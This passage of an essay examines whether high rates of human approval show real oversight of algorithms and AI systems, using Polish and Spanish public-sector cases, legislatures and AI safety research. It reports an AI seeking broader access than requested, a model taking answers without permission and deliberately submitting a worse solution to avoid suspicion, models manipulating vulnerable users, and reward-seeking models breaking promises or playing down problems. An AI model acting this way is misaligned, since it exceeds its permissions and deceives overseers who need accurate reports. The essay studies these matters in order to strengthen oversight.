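In an official evaluation, 44% of job-centre staff said the algorithm was useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Some of them might still have thought its answers were right, since a clerk can agree with a category and learn nothing from it. But it is hard to see the low correction rate as evidence that clerks thought the algorithm worked well.

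The rules made it easier to accept the computer's recommendation than to change it, because clerks had to justify their choice only if it differed. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) likewise reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. A clerk who was unsure or had a queue of people waiting therefore had a good reason to accept the recommendation.

Research on the clerks points to pressures of this kind. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who disliked the algorithm were reluctant to overrule it. It examined ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, management, working conditions and differences between clerks. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental habits that lead people to trust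 computers too much. It finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology also affect how well staff supervise an algorithm.

Clerks also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. Because they entered many of the answers themselves, they could choose answers that led to the category they wanted. GISWatch reports that some adjusted a profile to suit the unemployed person's expectations, while many others treated the computer's decision as final. If a clerk changed the answers rather than the result, the official figures counted this as agreement with the computer. The low correction rate therefore understates the clerks' influence, though nobody knows by how much.

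Clerks' acceptance was also poor evidence that the categories were right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the data about unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had adjusted the formula to fit their prior assumptions. An internal ministry report gave the intended split as 20% of people in the first category, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. A person's category thus depended partly on how many people the ministry wanted in each.

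Poland abandoned the system in 2019 after a legal challenge, not because anyone had decided that clerks approved too much. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, campaigned against the system and obtained the scoring rules through a freedom of information request. The country's human rights commissioner then asked the Constitutional Tribunal to examine the legal basis for collecting the data and people's lack of any way to challenge the result, and the Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018.

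### Spain's risk scores for victims of domestic violence

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman who has reported violence is to suffer it again. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) describes the process. An officer fills in a form about the incident and any aggravating circumstances, and the system gives a risk level from 0 ("not appreciated") to 4 ("extreme"). The officer then decides on protective measures, which range from periodic reports on the case to detaining the aggressor. In the version studied, the level estimated the risk of further violence of any severity, not specifically murder.

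Officers can raise the risk level if they think the danger is greater. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, which examines algorithms, reports that officers keep the automatic result in 95% of cases. Since protection depends on that result, Eticas concludes that the police are in effect letting an algorithm decide.

The figure is older than the audit makes it appear, so it may no longer describe what officers do. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces a figure of 95% to a 2014 study, seven years before Eticas began its audit. Eticas (2024) says it offered the authorities a free, confidential internal audit, but they never accepted, so it had to work from outside with limited access to the system.

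*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), drawing on earlier work, reports that officers mostly trusted the score despite warning signs. It calls this automation bias, meaning too much reliance on a system's output. This is a reason to doubt that officers kept 95% of the scores because that many were about right. The paper also notes that the authorities let officers raise scores precisely because ambiguous or badly timed questions could produce a score that was too low. Overrides were supposed to correct this known weakness, which makes their rarity more worrying.

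Officers' incentives may help explain the 95%. Raising a score commits the police to more protection, which takes staff and time, and makes the officer personally responsible for disagreeing with the system. An officer who keeps a low score avoids both, and can point to the official result if the woman is attacked again. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require evidence from the officers.

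Eticas found that only 35% of the women knew their risk score, so most could not easily tell the police why a low score was wrong. Of the women it interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén. The interviewees may not be typical, since Eticas worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence.

Some women died after receiving low scores, including Lobna Hemid, whose husband murdered her. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, cites a review of 98 homicides in which 55 of the women killed had a negligible or low score. It also reports that 247 women have been killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment.

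These deaths show that a low score could be badly wrong, but not how often officers should have overruled one. Women with negligible or low scores made up 56% of the deaths in the review, but if they were, say, 80% of all the women assessed, they would still have been less likely to be killed than the others. The totals also do not show what the officer in each case knew at the time. The original police files would be the most useful evidence, because they might show whether officers had already recorded signs of danger when they accepted a low score.

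## What the legislature research implies for reading approval of AI decisions

A bank's staff might approve 97% of the loan decisions its AI system proposes. An outsider who sees only that figure knows about as much as someone who sees only the vote totals of China's NPC. The approval is real if the staff would refuse most of the decisions they ought to refuse, and if a refusal would change what the bank does.

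### What to ask about the organisation

The best evidence from legislatures came from comparing early drafts with final laws and finding out who wanted the changes. An organisation that uses AI can do this more easily than a historian, because its software can record every version of a proposal. If a loan officer questions a proposed loan and the system then offers a smaller one, the record will include both versions and the officer's question.

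A change to a proposal is evidence of reviewers' influence only if the reviewers caused it. Anthropic describes a case in which one of its staff asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the mismatch. If a person had then approved a narrower request, the proposal would have improved before approval, but that person would not have caused the improvement. Russian bills pose the same problem, since an amendment submitted under a deputy's name may have come from a ministry.

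An observer should also look for withdrawn or pending proposals. In an office, these might be payments the system dropped after a reviewer asked a question, or jobs a person stopped halfway. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study of millions of interactions. Experienced users let the agent run without approving each step, but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. A count of refused permission prompts could miss those interruptions.

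Refused proposals are also worth tracking, because they can come back. Vietnam's railway proposal returned after 14 years, and Nguyen notes that it still did not address whether the state would have to subsidise the railway's running costs. An AI agent can resubmit a refused request within seconds, in slightly different words. If a reviewer refuses a payment twice and approves it on the third attempt, the money is still paid, even though the record contains two refusals.

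It also matters which decisions people refuse. Chinese delegates aimed much of their dissent at fairly safe targets. Reviewers of AI decisions might likewise correct the tone of a letter but never stop a profitable loan, because only stopping the loan would annoy a manager. Refusals that become more common as the possible harm grows are better evidence that review is a real constraint. If reviewers never refuse anything on one subject, the AI may handle that subject well, so an observer should also check how those decisions turned out.

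Few employees risk what Brazilian deputies risked, but refusing to approve an AI's decision can still put them at a disadvantage. Polish clerks had to justify a decision only when they disagreed with the computer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly. An observer could ask how long a refusal takes, how often managers reverse one, and what happened to the last person who refused something management badly wanted.

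Finally, someone with independent power may back a reviewer's refusal, as rival commanders backed Argentina's Legislative Advisory Commission. A reviewer whose boss earns a bonus for faster decisions has no such backer, but a compliance department that reports directly to the board might be one. Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist could correct a single scan report, and a committee could restrict the AI tool to certain patients.

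Extra overseers do not always add power. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI hiring system, they found that two official overseers might each leave the job to the other. They also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

### An example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much more an observer can learn from these questions than from the approval rate. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that approval at the bank is equally likely to be real or empty.

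A rate of 97% is likely in either case, so the observer puts its chance at 0.80 if approval is real and 0.95 if it is empty. The observer then finds that the system has substantially redrafted many proposals at reviewers' request. The chance of finding this is 0.60 if approval is real but only 0.10 if it is empty, since people who do not read proposals seldom ask for changes. Bayes' rule gives the odds in favour of real approval:

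$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.80}{0.95} \times \frac{0.60}{0.10} \approx 5.05$$

Odds of about 5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 83%.

| What the observer knows | Chance if approval is real | Chance if approval is empty | Belief that approval is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 50% |
| Staff approve 97% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 46% |
| Staff approve 97%, and reviewers obtained substantial redrafting | 0.60 | 0.10 | 83% |
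| Staff approve 97%, and a search found no such redrafting | 0.40 | 0.90 | 27% |

The approval rate changes the observer's belief by only four percentage points, while searching for redrafting changes it much more, whether or not any is found.

The result depends on the quality of the evidence about redrafting and on the observer's initial belief. If the records do not show who asked for the changes, and an automated check might have caused many of them, the chance of seeing those changes when approval is empty might be 0.30 instead of 0.10. The observer would then end with a 63% belief in real approval instead of 83%. With the original figures, an observer who began at 20% would reach 56%.

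Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that the approval rate and the amount of redrafting are independent once we know whether approval is real. They may not be, because reviewers who get their changes early have less left to refuse. A more careful observer would estimate the chance of seeing both facts together.

### Frightened deputies and tired reviewers

Delegates in an authoritarian legislature often know what they object to and keep quiet out of fear or ambition. A reviewer of AI decisions may never form an objection, because she was tired, had too little time or could not judge the proposal. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at watching a system passively for long periods. They also distinguish between having the right information, noticing it and understanding what it means, and a reviewer can fail at any of these.

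In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes each to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. These were small design workshops, so they show how the work felt to the experts rather than how many errors reviewers usually miss.

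The difference affects which remedies could work. A secret ballot might free a frightened deputy to vote no, but it would not help someone who has 15 seconds to read a page. The two problems can also occur together. A clerk with a long queue may not look closely at a case because she knows disagreeing would mean extra paperwork.

Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions also works differently for AI decisions. The rule constrains a ruler only if deputies would object to some proposals and he has to guess which. If reviewers would never notice a certain kind of harm, their review gives nobody a reason to avoid it.

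Researchers also need different methods to study approval of AI decisions. An interview may bring out a deputy's private objections, but a reviewer cannot report a danger she never noticed. Political scientists could not have planted a bad bill in the Supreme Soviet, but an organisation can plant a bad proposal among the real ones and see whether anyone refuses it, as Anthropic did in the test where people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

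### Rival ministries and copies of one model

As Noble found in Russia, rival ministries can check one another even through an obedient parliament. A finance ministry, for example, knows roughly what a defence bill will cost and has reason to object because it has to find the money.

A company might try to get the same benefit by having one AI system check another. But a copy of the model that made the proposal has had the same training and may have the same gaps. It also has no budget of its own to defend. It may still catch some errors, especially if it has different instructions or more information. Claude Code's automated classifier caught most of the planted commands in Anthropic's test, but those commands were clearly dangerous, so the result is little evidence of how well a checker would catch subtler mistakes that a model and its copy might both make.

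An outside tester with a reason to find faults is more like a rival ministry. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the classifier had missed, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

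Apollo designed these attacks to defeat the classifier, so 7% is not an estimate of how much it misses in ordinary use. Apollo also worked by agreement with Anthropic, whereas Argentina's navy could block a bill without the army's cooperation. Still, the exercise shows that a rival helps by looking for problems that a system's builders have overlooked.

Gaube and colleagues add that human oversight becomes harder when many AI agents interact, and that people may not be able to supervise them in real time. Organisations will then depend more on automated checks, so it will matter more whether those checks fail in the same cases as the systems they monitor.

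### Training a model on approval

British officials learned from experience what Parliament would accept. Developers can similarly train an AI model on people's approval so that it anticipates what they will accept. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and a second model usually learns to predict their ratings. Developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. By the time a user sees an answer, training has already removed much of what people would object to.

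A ruler who expects objections may change the policy itself. A model can change what it does, or only how its work looks. In simplified form, suppose that

$$\text{rating} = q + s$$

where $q$ is how good an answer is and $s$ is how much better it looks than it is. Training raises the sum, and the rating is the same whichever part has grown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accordingly describes positive feedback as a flawed proxy for good behaviour. It lists models that pander to users and answers that are hard to check among the results. It also notes that nobody outside the companies knows how far the most advanced models rely on these methods.

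Rulers and officials can try to make their work look better too, as China's Supreme People's Court did with its reports. But a ministry's lawyers can usually read a rival's bill themselves, while someone reviewing an AI's decisions may know only what the AI has told her about its work.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training a model on feedback seemed to make people worse at judging its answers. Evaluators' error rate rose after training from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks. On questions about a story, it rose from 42.9% to 58.5% in one version of the experiment and from 40.8% to 48.2% in another.

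*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious faults in that experiment. Its code cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the remaining text lacked the information needed to find the right answer. The model that scored the answers did not see the story. The trained model therefore had little chance of being right, but it could still learn to sound convincing.

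Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the story task with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the misleading effect disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the programming task. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the misleading effect did not return. The missing text therefore does not fully explain the original result.

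The researchers still accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, but their experiment suggests these incentives matter less when the model can find the right answer and the scorer can recognise it. For a company, this means reviewers who can check the facts improve both current decisions and any model later trained on their approvals.

Training on users' approval can also produce behaviour that is hard to see in an average. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. If 2% of real users were vulnerable, an auditor who read the conversations of 20 randomly chosen people would have about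 a two-in-three chance of finding no vulnerable users.

### What the reward-seeking experiment found

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model will behave the same as one that does what its developers intend, just as loyal deputies and frightened ones cast the same votes.

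*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that set the grader's preferences against the developers' to tell the two kinds of model apart. The researchers took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented articles and memos. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing a task by any means and company leaders who wanted honesty. For the others, the documents reversed these preferences. In the test, a copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

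| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Someone who saw only its 9% would miss this and think it much more honest than the early version. The late version also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, where it could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

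The team found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders or an invented EU law. Their choices between users, leaders and the law changed comparatively little, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to every authority. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but mixed on the other two.

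The team tested the method on other models trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified that party, although a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

These results show that training can make a model's good behaviour depend on what it has learned about its scorer. Højmark and colleagues warn that further training against bad behaviour may change only the model's beliefs about what earns a reward. The results do not show how a released model treats a human reviewer, because the o3 versions had no safety training, most of the tests involved coding, and the grader was software.

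Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model describes a case in which the model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model anticipated an objection, but this made its misconduct harder to notice instead of preventing it. A reviewer can guard against this by checking the work itself, for instance by rerunning a test instead of reading the agent's summary.

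### Earned trust or lost control

Some people read a high approval rate as a sign of earned trust, much as a manager stops checking every entry made by a reliable accountant. A model may also have learned from earlier objections, so fewer refusals could mean the process has worked. Claude Code users' frequent rejection of plans fits this view, as does the finding that experienced users interrupt more often, since people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt.

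Others read the same approval rate as a loss of control. Anthropic takes this view of its own permission prompts and calls the problem "approval fatigue". By June 2026, 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. But some of them might have done so because they had good reasons to trust the agent.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives a more worrying reason for doubt. It reports that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, including playing down problems in their work. It argues that such motives could eventually lead to humans losing power to AI, though it acknowledges that this analysis is speculative. If an AI plays down a problem, even an attentive reviewer may miss it and approve the work.

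The two sides may be describing different users and different tasks. More interruptions by experienced users would not show which side is right, because these users may give the agent harder work that needs more correction. A better test would plant harmful requests in the ordinary work of both new and experienced users. Experienced users should catch at least as many as newcomers if they have learned when to trust the agent, and fewer if they have merely got used to approving. Some of the planted requests should come with a reassuring but false description, since reviewers who catch only obvious dangers would still be easy to mislead.
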